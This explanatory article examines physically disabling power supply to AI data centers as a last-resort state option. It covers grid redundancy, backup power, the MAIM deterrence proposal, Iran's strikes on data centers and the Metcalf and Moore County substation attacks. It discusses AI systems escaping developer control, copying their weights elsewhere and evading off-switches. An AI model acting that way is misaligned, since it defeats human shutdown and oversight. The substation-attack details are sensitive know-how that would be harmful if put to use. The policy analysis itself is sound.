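# Physically disabling the power supply of AI data centers as a last-resort option for states

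## What would it mean to disable a data center's power supply?

Disabling an AI data center's power supply would mean physically damaging the electrical equipment that feeds its computers, so that they stay off until someone repairs it. This is discussed as a last resort for states that have run out of milder ways to stop a dangerous AI project. The idea comes mostly from writing on deterrence, particularly a proposal called MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), under which states threaten to sabotage each other's most destabilizing AI projects. Advanced AI runs on large numbers of specialized chips, which can't work without electricity, but how effective an attack on the power supply would be depends partly on engineering and partly on who is trying to stop what.

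### What the electricity is for

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers, data storage and network equipment. The computing equipment uses roughly half of a data center's electricity and cooling uses about another 40%, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a report for the US Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). Lighting, security systems and losses in the wiring account for the rest.

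AI developers use data centers to train models and to run them. During training, the chips process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Running a model means applying the finished weights to new requests, and many copies can run in different places at once. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. During training, developers also save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which training can resume after an interruption. A power cut stops the work but does not erase weights or checkpoints already in storage.

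Training keeps chips in almost constant use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a test in which eight advanced chips trained a large model for eight hours. The chips were busy 93% of the time on average and used 62 kilowatt-hours, about what an average American household uses in two days. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

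### From the power plant to the data center

The grid has three parts: generation, transmission and distribution. According to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by staff at FERC, the US federal energy regulator, power plants produce electricity at about 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers near the plant then raise it to between 100,000 and 765,000 volts for transmission lines, which carry bulk power over long distances.

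The high voltage reduces the power lost as heat. The power a line carries is its voltage times its current, while the power it loses as heat is its resistance times the square of the current. Doubling the voltage means half the current can deliver the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter.

A transformer changes voltage using two coils of wire around a shared core, and the ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of the voltages. The large power transformers of the high-voltage grid are heavy and usually custom-built. They sit in substations, where lines meet and operators switch electricity between them or change its voltage. Substations also contain switching, protection and control equipment, according to EPA's *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*. Near customers, substations lower the voltage again, and distribution lines carry the electricity the rest of the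 way. American homes receive 120 and 240 volts. Large industrial customers, including big data centers, take their supply at much higher voltages, and some take it directly from the transmission system.

Commercial arrangements vary more. Most data centers buy from the local utility, as Lawson and colleagues explain, and get the same mix of power over the same lines as its other customers. Others sign a contract with a particular power plant, but the plant still feeds the grid and the data center still draws from it. A smaller group builds or buys its own plant and takes power from it directly. One industry analysis that Lawson and colleagues cite found that a quarter of planned data center capacity was intended to use such private plants, but only 2 gigawatts of this was operating by mid-2026. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects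 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, and adds that most data centers prefer a grid connection. Losing the grid therefore still means losing the main supply at most sites, though this will be less true each year.

### How much power a large AI site uses

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures the rate at which a site draws electricity. According to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, traditional data centers draw 10 to 25 MW, and the largest AI centers can exceed 100 MW. The IEA equates 100 MW with the consumption of 100,000 households. The Congressional Research Service puts the number of households at 80,000, using the American average of 10,566 kilowatt-hours per household per year.

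The biggest sites are now ten times that size. The research group Epoch AI tracks the industry through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site operating in November 2026 has a capacity of about 1,037 MW, more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. The largest site under construction should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

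Epoch AI reports that its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the true figure for the largest site could easily be 750 MW or 1,400 MW. The estimate also covers only the computing hardware. With cooling and other overheads, a site with 1,000 MW of computing would need roughly 1,200 to 1,400 MW at peak. Finally, the estimate is of capacity, which the site may not always use in full.

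The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 estimate that training one large model took 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to power San Francisco for three days. Today's largest AI data center could use that much in about two days, though not necessarily all on one model. Operators often split a data center among many users and tasks, so a loss of power would also interrupt whatever else was running there.

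### Redundancy and backup power

A broken line or transformer often causes no outage, because engineers plan the grid on the assumption that equipment will fail. They plan this way because one failure can cause others. Electricity flows along every available path between generators and customers, so when one line fails, its share of the power immediately shifts to the others. If that overloads them, automatic protection disconnects them too, and the failure spreads. On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio reached eastern Canada and then New York and New England.

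The main safeguard is the N-1 criterion. As FERC staff describe it, operators must always run the system so that if its most important generator or transmission facility unexpectedly failed, the rest would stay within safe emergency limits. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could withstand the next one. Most areas meet a stricter standard and can lose two or more facilities at once. Protective devices also help by disconnecting the smallest possible section around a fault. They often reconnect it automatically after a short delay, since many faults, such as those caused by lightning or a branch on a line, clear by themselves.

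This protects the network but does not guarantee power to every customer. Local outages still happen, and some customers cannot tolerate even short ones. Data centers therefore usually have backup power from batteries and from generators that burn diesel or natural gas. Owners pay for this equipment and expect to run it for only a few hours a year, mainly in emergencies. It can take over on a very large scale. *Large Load Risk*, by the regional grid reliability body Texas RE, reports that data centers in Northern Virginia moved roughly 3,000 MW of demand to backup sources on July 22, 2026, after a fault on a transmission line. Evidence that a data center lost grid power is therefore not enough to show that its AI stopped.

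### Disconnection, physical disabling and destruction

Discussions of "cutting the power" or "taking out a data center" tend to conflate three acts with very different consequences. Disconnection means switching off a customer's supply without damage. Physical disabling means making the supply equipment unusable until someone repairs or replaces it. Destruction means wrecking the data center building and the chips inside.

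| | Disconnection | Physical disabling of supply | Destruction of the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it ends | Someone closes the switch | Crews repair, replace or route around the damage | The owner rebuilds and buys new chips |
| How fast it stops the computing | Fast, if the order also covers backup power | Uncertain, because backup power may take over | At once |
| Who must cooperate | The utility or grid operator, and the site's operator for backup power | Nobody on the receiving end | Nobody on the receiving end |
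| What happens to the chips | They survive | They normally survive | They are lost |

Grid operators routinely disconnect equipment by opening switches and circuit breakers, either for maintenance or to contain a disturbance. Governments have recently extended this practice to data centers. Lawson and colleagues describe a 2025 Texas law that provides for disconnecting data centers first when electricity runs short. In May 2026, the US Department of Energy authorized PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to direct the use of data centers' backup generators as a last resort to prevent blackouts.

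These measures are meant to relieve the grid, so a data center can satisfy them by switching to its own generators and keep its computers running. A government that wanted to stop the computing would have to order that specifically, and would need both the utility and the site's operator to comply.

Physical disabling needs no such cooperation, which is most of its appeal to a state with no authority over the site. But the attacker gives up control over the outcome. It cannot restore power the next morning, as a utility can, or know in advance how long the effect will last. Service may return well before anyone replaces the broken equipment, since operators can often reroute power and many utilities keep spares. The same equipment may also supply homes and hospitals.

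Destroying a data center differs from disabling its power supply because it removes the compute itself. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which gives some idea of the recovery time. Rebuilding could take longer if chips were scarce, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips depend on to last through at least the end of 2027. The agency also notes that data centers have already been targets in conflict zones.

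The literature does not always distinguish damage to a data center's power supply from damage to the data center itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced MAIM, refers to "physical damage that disables AI infrastructure", which could mean a wrecked substation or a wrecked server hall. A government whose infrastructure was attacked would see a large difference between the two.

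None of the three acts reliably gets rid of a model. A developer with a copy of the weights or a recent checkpoint at another site can continue there if it has enough chips.

### A rival's project, or a system at home

Two quite different emergencies bring up this option, and arguments that work for one often fail for the other.

In the first case, a state acts against a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons why it might: the rival could succeed and gain an overwhelming military advantage, or it could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. They cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The acting state has no legal authority over the data center and no cooperative utility to cut the power, so it would have to use some form of sabotage, up to physical attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025),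 a critical discussion of the proposal, treats physical attack as the last resort after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. Because the opponent is a government, it can repair the damage, shift the work to other sites, and retaliate. The attacker can expect a single strike to cause a delay at most, and the larger hope is that the threat alone will make a strike unnecessary.

In the second case, a government acts on its own territory against an AI system that its developer no longer controls. The state has courts, police, a regulator, and a utility that will normally follow a lawful order, and the developer probably wants the system off too. The obvious step is to disconnect the power. Damaging the equipment makes sense only if that fails, for example because an operator refuses or the controls no longer respond. The possibility that the model's weights have been copied elsewhere is a bigger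 concern than retaliation by another state, since cutting the power to one building would then achieve little.

The two cases can overlap. If a developer loses control of an AI system, both its own government and foreign governments have reason to want the data center running it switched off. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategic options, describes a world of mutual sabotage threats and notes that, with some changes, it would resemble a global "Off Switch", in which countries monitor each other's AI activity and keep the ability to stop it. In a loss-of-control emergency, a foreign government might achieve more with a warning and good evidence than with an attack, because the site's operators are the ones who can shut it down quickly and without damage.

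## Where do deterrence proposals place attacks on power supply?

Deterrence proposals place attacks on power supply late in a list of escalating hostile steps, after spying and covert sabotage, and discuss them only briefly. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists power plants twice, as a target for cyberattacks and as a target for physical force. It does not mention substations or transmission lines. Power supply is a small part of an argument about why states would sabotage each other's AI projects, and the case for attacking it depends on that argument.

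### Why a state would sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask how a state should view a rival that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that the state's survival would be at risk whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it, so the state doesn't need to work out which is more likely. People who disagree about whether superintelligence can be controlled can therefore agree that the project has to stop.

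The case for deterrence depends on superintelligence being decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend that premise by pointing to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A country that started one could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody else could close. Promises of peaceful use wouldn't help much, since Russia, for example, would have no reason to trust American assurances. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think tank report on US-China competition, concludes that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might not work. AGI is usually defined as AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.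 The two positions are therefore compatible, but a government would have to judge whether its rival was about to build AGI or superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threatened states would be willing and able to sabotage the project rather than wait. They note that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Protecting these data centers would take time and money that the project needs for the race.

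Finally, a government that expects its project to fail through sabotage has less reason to start one. Suppose a project costs C, is worth V if it succeeds, and has a probability p of being stopped by rivals. Its expected gain is (1 − p)V − C, which is negative only when p is greater than 1 − C/V. If success is worth ten times the cost, rivals need a better than 90% chance of stopping the project for the threat of failure alone to make it not worth starting. If being stopped also brought a punishment as large as V, a chance above 45% would be enough. A large chance of losing control of the AI would also lower the required probability, because it makes success worth less.

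The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAD threatens retaliation, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. (The distinction was less clear at first. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that accompanied the original paper, warned that destabilizing projects would "provoke retaliation".) Because MAIM relies on preemption, an attack on power supply has to come before the rival finishes its superintelligence to be of any use, while nuclear retaliation would be just as terrible a week late.

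Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. They present MAIM as the situation states will find themselves in anyway, and most of their recommendations are meant to make it less dangerous. This is a fair distinction, but a threat only deters if the state making it has prepared to carry it out, and the TIME op-ed calls on the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities.

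### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder lists hostile steps from mildest to most severe. The one in *Superintelligence Strategy* runs roughly as follows.

| Rung | What the state does | Where power supply comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers intelligence about the rival's AI projects | Not a target |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades a project, so that it disappoints or fails | Not singled out |
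| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts a project by attacking computer systems | Data centers or "corresponding power plants" |
| *Kinetic threshold* | | |
| Kinetic attack | Uses physical force | The same targets |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | No special role |

Espionage comes first because a state has to know which project is dangerous before it can act against it. The victim of covert sabotage may mistake it for an ordinary technical failure, and even a victim that suspects the truth can avoid a public confrontation. But sabotage that nobody notices gives the rival no warning, whereas an overt cyberattack interrupts the work and also shows the rival that someone is willing to go further.

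Above that is the kinetic threshold, which separates cyberattacks from physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders might consider crossing it if everything else failed, reasoning that letting one actor dominate or destroy the world would be worse. But they call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" because they expect the lower rungs to be enough. At the top of the ladder, the conflict is no longer specifically about AI and follows the escalation ladders that nuclear powers already have.

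Physically disabling a data center's power supply would usually fall on the kinetic rung of the escalation ladder, just below broader hostilities. A cyberattack on a power plant is harder to classify. If it only shut the plant down, the effect would resemble a disconnection, and the operator could restart the plant. If it broke equipment, it would physically disable the supply, as a kinetic attack would. Because the ladder sorts attacks by method, two attacks that caused the same blackout, for hospitals as well as data centers, could end up on different rungs.

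The victim's government might not accept the ladder's ordering either. To show that a threat can work without a precisely defined trigger, Hendrycks and Khoja mention that US generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Power plants are critical infrastructure, so this also suggests that some cyberattacks belong much higher on the ladder. A state that launched a cyberattack on a power plant, believing this was safely below the kinetic threshold, could badly misjudge how the other side would see it.

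Later accounts of the proposal describe the targets differently. The TIME op-ed mentions only cyberattacks on data centers and omits power. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes MAIM as including kinetic strikes on "compute and energy infrastructure", which would cover the whole electricity system, not only power plants. Nobody seems to have argued for one version over the others.

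### Plants, substations and lines

Most data centers draw power from the grid rather than from a plant of their own, so the phrase "corresponding power plants" does not fit them. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid should withstand the loss of any single generator. An attack on a plant could therefore do considerable harm to the surrounding region and leave the data center running.

An attack on power supply can target either the power plant or the link, meaning the lines and substations between the grid and the site. The choice changes the attack in several ways, but none reliably favors either target.

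The most obvious difference is how long repairs take. Serious damage to a power plant could keep it out of service for a long time. Damage to the link between the plant and the data center may be easier to repair, which makes an attack on it sound more proportionate but also means the effect could be short. However, some substation equipment, particularly large power transformers, can take very long to replace, so an attacker could not count on the damage being temporary.

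The effect on other people also differs. The loss of a power plant is spread across the whole grid, and there may be no outages if there is enough spare generation. The loss of a line or substation is felt locally, and a nearby town loses power too if the same equipment serves it. An outside government might not be able to tell from a map of the data center alone whether the equipment also serves a town.

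The victim's interpretation of the attack is harder to predict. Damage to a connection that serves only an AI site would be easier to explain as an attempt to stop that site, while an attack on a regional power plant might look like the start of a campaign against the country's economy. But in either case, the victim would have no credible explanation in the first few hours. Grid equipment also supplies military bases and government offices, so a cautious commander would have to consider that the data center might not be the main target. The attacker could announce its purpose, but states planning a larger attack have an incentive to make the same announcement.

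*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't examine attacks on power supply in detail, probably because they are a minor part of its escalation ladder. A government that wanted to use this option would have to do so.

### Measures meant to limit the harm

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect MAIM to stay stable without maintenance. They propose several measures to keep it from turning into a wider war. Some of these measures suit attacks on power supply better than others do.

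One measure is to make the escalation ladder clear in advance. Each side should know what the other is prepared to do, and in response to what, so that neither mistakes limited sabotage for the start of an invasion. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that an intelligence recursion could serve as one redline, a threshold that would trigger sabotage. They don't think redlines have to be exact. States can leave some ambiguity, keep talking, and if necessary use mild early sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far.

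This is in some tension with another part of their proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it never learns who did it. That may be true when a developer is deciding whether to start a project, but it is less reassuring after a blackout, when a government that doesn't know who caused it also can't know which escalation ladder the attacker had in mind.

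Remote siting is the measure most directly concerned with protecting civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large AI data centers far from large cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos during the Cold War, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critical article, describes the proposal as building data centers in rural areas, where states could target them without civilian casualties.

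Remote siting protects civilians much better from an attack on the building than from an attack on its electricity. A data center in the desert may be a hundred miles from the nearest town and still share a power line or a power plant with it. To protect civilians from an attack on the power supply, the site would have to be electrically separate, with its own plant that serves no other customers. Remote siting also makes an attack on a country's most valuable computers easier to justify. It would be odd for a government to accept this alone, though it might agree if its rival did the same.

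Transparency and inspections are meant to keep states from attacking the wrong data center or too many of them. Most data centers run ordinary services, and a state might not be able to tell these apart from a superintelligence project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They also describe inspections by AI, which could examine a facility's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja add location verification, which would let states confirm where AI chips are. They concede that governments won't hurry to adopt such measures without a strong reason, but think the danger of sabotage could provide one.

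Good information would be especially valuable before an attack on power supply, because a power cut can't stop one training run without also shutting down a hospital's records system on the next floor. If an inspection found the dangerous project, states could demand that the operator stop only that project.

The most cooperative measure is a joint off-switch, an agreed way for rival states to halt AI activity they consider too dangerous. In effect, it would replace physical disabling with something closer to disconnection, though it would also have to cover backup power. It would be politically difficult because states would have to give a rival some control over their most important technology, and trust that the switch worked and that the rival would not use it to gain an advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to gain some years until states can adopt a more verifiable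 arrangement, and argue that rivals are unlikely to accept voluntary halts unless someone can detect and stop violations.

### The "Threat of Sabotage" regime

Two months after the MAIM paper, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which describes a similar scenario called "Threat of Sabotage". In this scenario, countries keep their AI at a low level because each expects the others to interfere if it goes further. Barnett and Scher treat it as one of four possible futures and prefer a different one.

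In their account, the regime's stability depends on how well countries can see each other's AI progress (visibility), how reliably they can disrupt it (sabotage capability), and how long a country would need to get secretly from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one (breakout time). The regime can hold only if other countries can notice and respond within the breakout time. If a breakout took six months and other countries needed four to discover it, they would have two months left to agree on what they had seen, decide what to do, and make it work. A power cut might take effect quickly, but it would not speed up detection, and it would have to last long enough to matter.

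Countries could improve their chances by allowing more monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies did with reconnaissance flights, or by dismantling data centers and chip factories to lengthen the breakout time. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility of an agreement not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines, where rivals could not see or reach them.

AI projects would therefore need enough security to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but not so much that rival governments could no longer spy on them and sabotage them. Governments would have to keep security within that range even though each would have an incentive to exceed it. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage can be repeated, since the victim learns from each attack what to defend against, and workable methods could eventually run out.

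Barnett and Scher's ladder includes cyberattacks, tampering with models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. They list "interfering with data center power supply" as an example alongside tampering with training data, disrupting chip manufacturing and kinetic attacks on data centers, but don't give it a separate rung. This wording is broader than "corresponding power plants", since it could include a substation or a power line, and it doesn't specify whether the interference is physical. Barnett and Scher give these examples in a research question about how effective such methods would be and whether they would provoke further escalation, and they don't claim to know the answers.

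They do rate the regime overall, judging its risk of war to be high, its risk of losing control of AI medium, and its risk of misuse low. They rate all three risks as low for their preferred scenario, an internationally agreed Off Switch followed by a halt to advanced AI development. These ratings are the judgment of two researchers who favor a halt, and are based on analysis, not measurement. But the high rating for war is notable because the regime is meant to prevent a dangerous race between states. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to such worries by arguing that the race itself creates the danger, with or without MAIM.

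### Calls for strikes, and what governments have said

The idea of attacking data centers to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME, in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also proposed a limit on computing power that would fall over time and tracking of every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

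Yudkowsky's proposal and MAIM resemble each other mainly in their final step. Yudkowsky wanted states to enforce a common rule that would bind them too, and he rejected the idea that AI was a contest between national interests. MAIM takes that contest as its starting point and is meant to make it stable. Yudkowsky's proposal involved destroying the data center itself and did not include cutting its power.

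By 2026, similar ideas had reached mainstream security policy in Washington, though as questions to study. In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration national security official, recommends that policymakers run a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The headline makes the report sound more favorable to strikes than it is. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

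No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM or anything like it as official doctrine. The US military's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 mentions an "AI arms race" (Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*), but in a sentence about replacing system components quickly. The memorandum also has a classified annex, and plans to sabotage a rival's AI would almost certainly be secret, so the lack of a public doctrine is little evidence that no such plans exist. The most relevant public step by governments has been diplomatic. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. An agreement on redlines or inspections would have to begin there.

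The most explicit official threat against an AI data center came from Iran, and its reasoning was quite different from that of the deterrence proposals. On April 3, 2026, a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video threatening the Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), Iran made the threat conditional on the United States bombing Iranian power plants and desalination facilities, as President Trump had threatened to do. TechSpot reports that the spokesman promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of power plants, energy infrastructure and IT facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders.

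Iran had already acted on part of this. On March 1, according to Small Wars Journal, its drones hit Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours. At least one state is therefore willing to attack commercial data centers in wartime, and the effects can quickly reach people with no connection to the conflict.

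But Iran threatened a data center to protect its own power plants. Under MAIM, a state would threaten a rival's power plants to keep it from building superintelligence. The Iranian statement also listed both power plants and data centers as targets for reprisal. If a government attacked a power plant to interrupt a rival's AI work, the rival might retaliate against a power supply that had nothing to do with AI.

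## What did the Metcalf and Moore County attacks show?

The Metcalf and Moore County attacks showed that the damage to a substation is a poor guide to how many people lose power. In April 2013, unknown attackers did more than $15 million of damage at a large California substation, and hardly any customers noticed. In December 2022, an attack on two substations in North Carolina left most of a county without electricity for days, and one woman died. People often cite both attacks as proof that the grid is fragile, but they are weaker evidence about AI data centers because neither was an attempt to cut off a single large customer with its own backup power.

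### Metcalf, April 2013

Metcalf is a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) transmission substation south of San Jose that helps supply the Bay Area. After the attack on April 16, 2013, the state's grid operator asked residents and businesses in Silicon Valley to save electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Gunfire Damages Key Transmission Hub in California's Bay Area System*. Officials also prevented a major blackout by rerouting power around the damage (Marketplace, 2023).

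News reports, including Marketplace's, usually say that the attackers at Metcalf damaged 17 transformers. *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014), a summary by the state utility regulator, CPUC, lists 13 transformers and four other pieces of equipment, so someone probably counted all 17 as transformers. The summary puts the cost of restoration at $15.4 million, which matches the usual figure of more than $15 million.

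The same summary lists no outages, and CPUC staff also wrote in *Regulation of Physical Security for the Electric Distribution System* that no customers lost power. Other accounts mention brief outages in nearby neighborhoods, and a UNC Charlotte question-and-answer page on grid attacks refers to "little loss of power." Either way, the effect on customers was tiny, even though repairs took 27 days, according to Mic's *There Was a Potential Terrorist Attack in California in 2013*.

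In response to the attack, PG&E announced in 2014 that it would spend $100 million over three years on substation security, more than six times the cost of repairing the damage.

Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired FERC at the time, called the Metcalf attack domestic terrorism, but the FBI did not believe a terrorist organization was responsible. Power Magazine reported that police had made no arrests and named no suspects more than a year and a half after the attack, and this was still true in 2026.

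### Moore County, December 2022

On the evening of December 3, 2022, an attack disabled two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina. The best official account of the immediate effects is from Jim Robb, head of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes the grid's reliability standards. Robb (2023) told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that about 42,000 customers lost power during a cold spell and that five undamaged substations also had to shut down. Early news reports gave about 40,000, and RTO Insider's *Duke Completes Power Restoration After NC Substation Attack* gives 45,000. A customer is an account, usually a household or a business, so more people were affected than these figures show.

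Most customers who lost power in the Moore County attack waited about four days to get it back. About 35,000 still had no power on December 6. By the next afternoon the number had fallen to about 1,200, and Duke had repaired or replaced all the damaged substation equipment. A few areas waited as long as five days, according to Transformers Magazine's *Mystery lingers after Moore County substation attack*.

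The county's hospital ran on generators, as did the water and sewer services in the town of Southern Pines. Schools closed for four days, and the authorities imposed a nightly curfew. Karin Zoanelli, an 87-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, died after the outage stopped the machine that supplied her with oxygen. WSOC-TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026) reports that the state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and found that the machine's failure had "precipitated her demise". Such a ruling means that another person's actions caused the death, but it does not establish who was responsible or what crime they committed.

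Investigators had made no arrests in the Moore County attack as of December 4, 2026, according to WSOC-TV. Warrants unsealed in December 2024 showed that they had followed up many tips without success, according to ABC11's *Targeted attack on Duke Energy power grids in Moore County remains unsolved*. The motive is unknown, and a reward of up to $100,000 is still on offer.

### Why one attack caused a long outage and the other almost none

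In these two attacks, how long customers went without power depended more on whether the rest of the network could supply them than on how long repairs took. Metcalf's repairs took nearly seven times as long as Moore County's, but its customers did not have to wait for them because electricity could reach the area through other lines and from other power plants. In Moore County, the remaining network could not supply most of the customers, so they got their power back only as Duke fixed the equipment.

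The N-1 criterion doesn't guarantee that a region can lose much of a large substation without trouble, and the request to save electricity after Metcalf suggests that operators were worried. But when a network has several routes to the same place, operators can redirect power, start other generators and ask customers to use less.

Local networks can have this kind of redundancy too. Depending on how the utility designed the system, another substation can sometimes take over the customers of a damaged one, according to *Security and Resilience for California Electric Distribution Infrastructure* (Battis, Kurtovich and O'Donnell, 2018), written for the California regulator. The paper also argues that even a coordinated attack on local substations would be unlikely to cause a blackout that spread across the wider grid.

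The Moore County blackout lasted for days but stayed local. Industrial Cyber's *NERC 2023 State of Reliability finds cyber and physical security* reports that NERC's annual review for 2022 found no effect on the bulk power system (the high-voltage network that serves whole regions) from the attacks late that year, although tens of thousands of customers lost power. According to Transformers Magazine, Duke has since worked on the local network so that a single failure doesn't cut power to thousands of people.

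On Christmas Day 2022, three weeks after the Moore County attack, two men damaged four substations near Tacoma, Washington. A U.S. Attorney's Office press release, *Two charged with attacks on four Pierce County power substations* (2023), estimated the damage at $3 million. CBS News reports the Justice Department's figure of more than 14,000 customers without power, while The Columbian's *Man sentenced in Christmas Day 2022 attacks on Pierce County substations* gives more than 30,000 across two utilities. The Justice Department's figure may leave out some affected customers, but even the higher figure is below Moore County's.

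In Tacoma, too, service returned before permanent repairs were complete. A photograph in KUOW's *Pierce County power-grid attacker sentenced to federal prison* shows a mobile, trailer-mounted substation parked behind one of the damaged sites on January 16, so the utility was apparently still relying on temporary equipment three weeks after the attack.

Unlike the other two cases, this one has a known motive. The FBI arrested the two men within a week, and both pleaded guilty. They told investigators that they had cut the power to break into businesses and cash machines. Thousands of households lost electricity on Christmas Day, although the men were interested in only a few buildings.

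### The security standard that followed Metcalf

The Metcalf attack affected policy much more than it affected the electricity supply. Before 2013, American officials and analysts who worried about attacks on the grid were mostly thinking about hackers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018). The existing reliability standards did not specifically require companies to protect their equipment from physical attack. In March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write a standard that did. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, that November, and companies had until November 2016 to meet all its requirements.

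Under CIP-014, the owners of large transmission substations must:

- work out which of their substations are critical to the wider grid;
- assess the threats to those sites;
- write a physical security plan and carry it out.

An independent party must check the list of critical sites, the threat assessment and the plan. A substation is critical if its loss could make the wider grid unstable, split it in an uncontrolled way, or start a chain of failures like the one that spread from Ohio to New York in 2003. The standard is therefore meant to prevent regional blackouts, not outages that stay within one county, however long and harmful.

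Early reviews were fairly positive. By February 2018, NERC had audited about 45% of the companies with critical sites and found 19 cases of noncompliance. None of the eight it had finished assessing was serious. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the grid was probably more secure than it had been five years earlier, but called its security "a work in progress". NERC keeps the detailed audit results confidential, so outsiders can't verify much of this.

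California also passed its own law in 2014, SB 699, telling the state regulator to consider security rules for local distribution equipment, which the federal standard does not cover. Battis and colleagues recommended that utilities balance physical protection against resilience, the ability to limit an outage and recover from it. They pointed out that most security incidents on local networks were minor crimes such as vandalism and copper theft, so treating every site as a likely target for a planned attack would waste money.

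After the attacks of late 2022, FERC asked NERC in December whether the standard covered the right substations, whether companies were assessing risk properly, and whether every transmission substation should have a minimum level of protection. Robb presented NERC's answers the following April. NERC considered the standard's coverage adequate but found that companies assessed risk inconsistently, sometimes without the technical studies it expected.

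NERC also advised against a uniform minimum. Robb argued that protection is expensive, losing a less important substation has only local effects, and utilities differ in how quickly they can isolate a damaged site and restore service. A utility with good spares and alternative routes may not need the same fence as one without them. He left room for further study. Speakers at a later conference organized by FERC and NERC also opposed mandatory minimum rules, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014*. A security specialist quoted in Utility Dive, however, found the decision not to expand the standard "curious".

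After Moore County, NERC's argument looks reasonable but incomplete. Duke's work on its local network is an improvement that a rule about fences and cameras would not have required. But the "only local effects" included a death and four days without power for a county. Whether that justifies more spending depends on how much it is worth paying to prevent rare local disasters, which CIP-014 was never designed to determine.

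The revised standard, CIP-014-4, keeps the original approach. It clarifies how companies must assess risk and document their work but does not widen coverage, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. FERC (2026) approved the revised standard on September 10, 2026, nearly four years after the Moore County attack.

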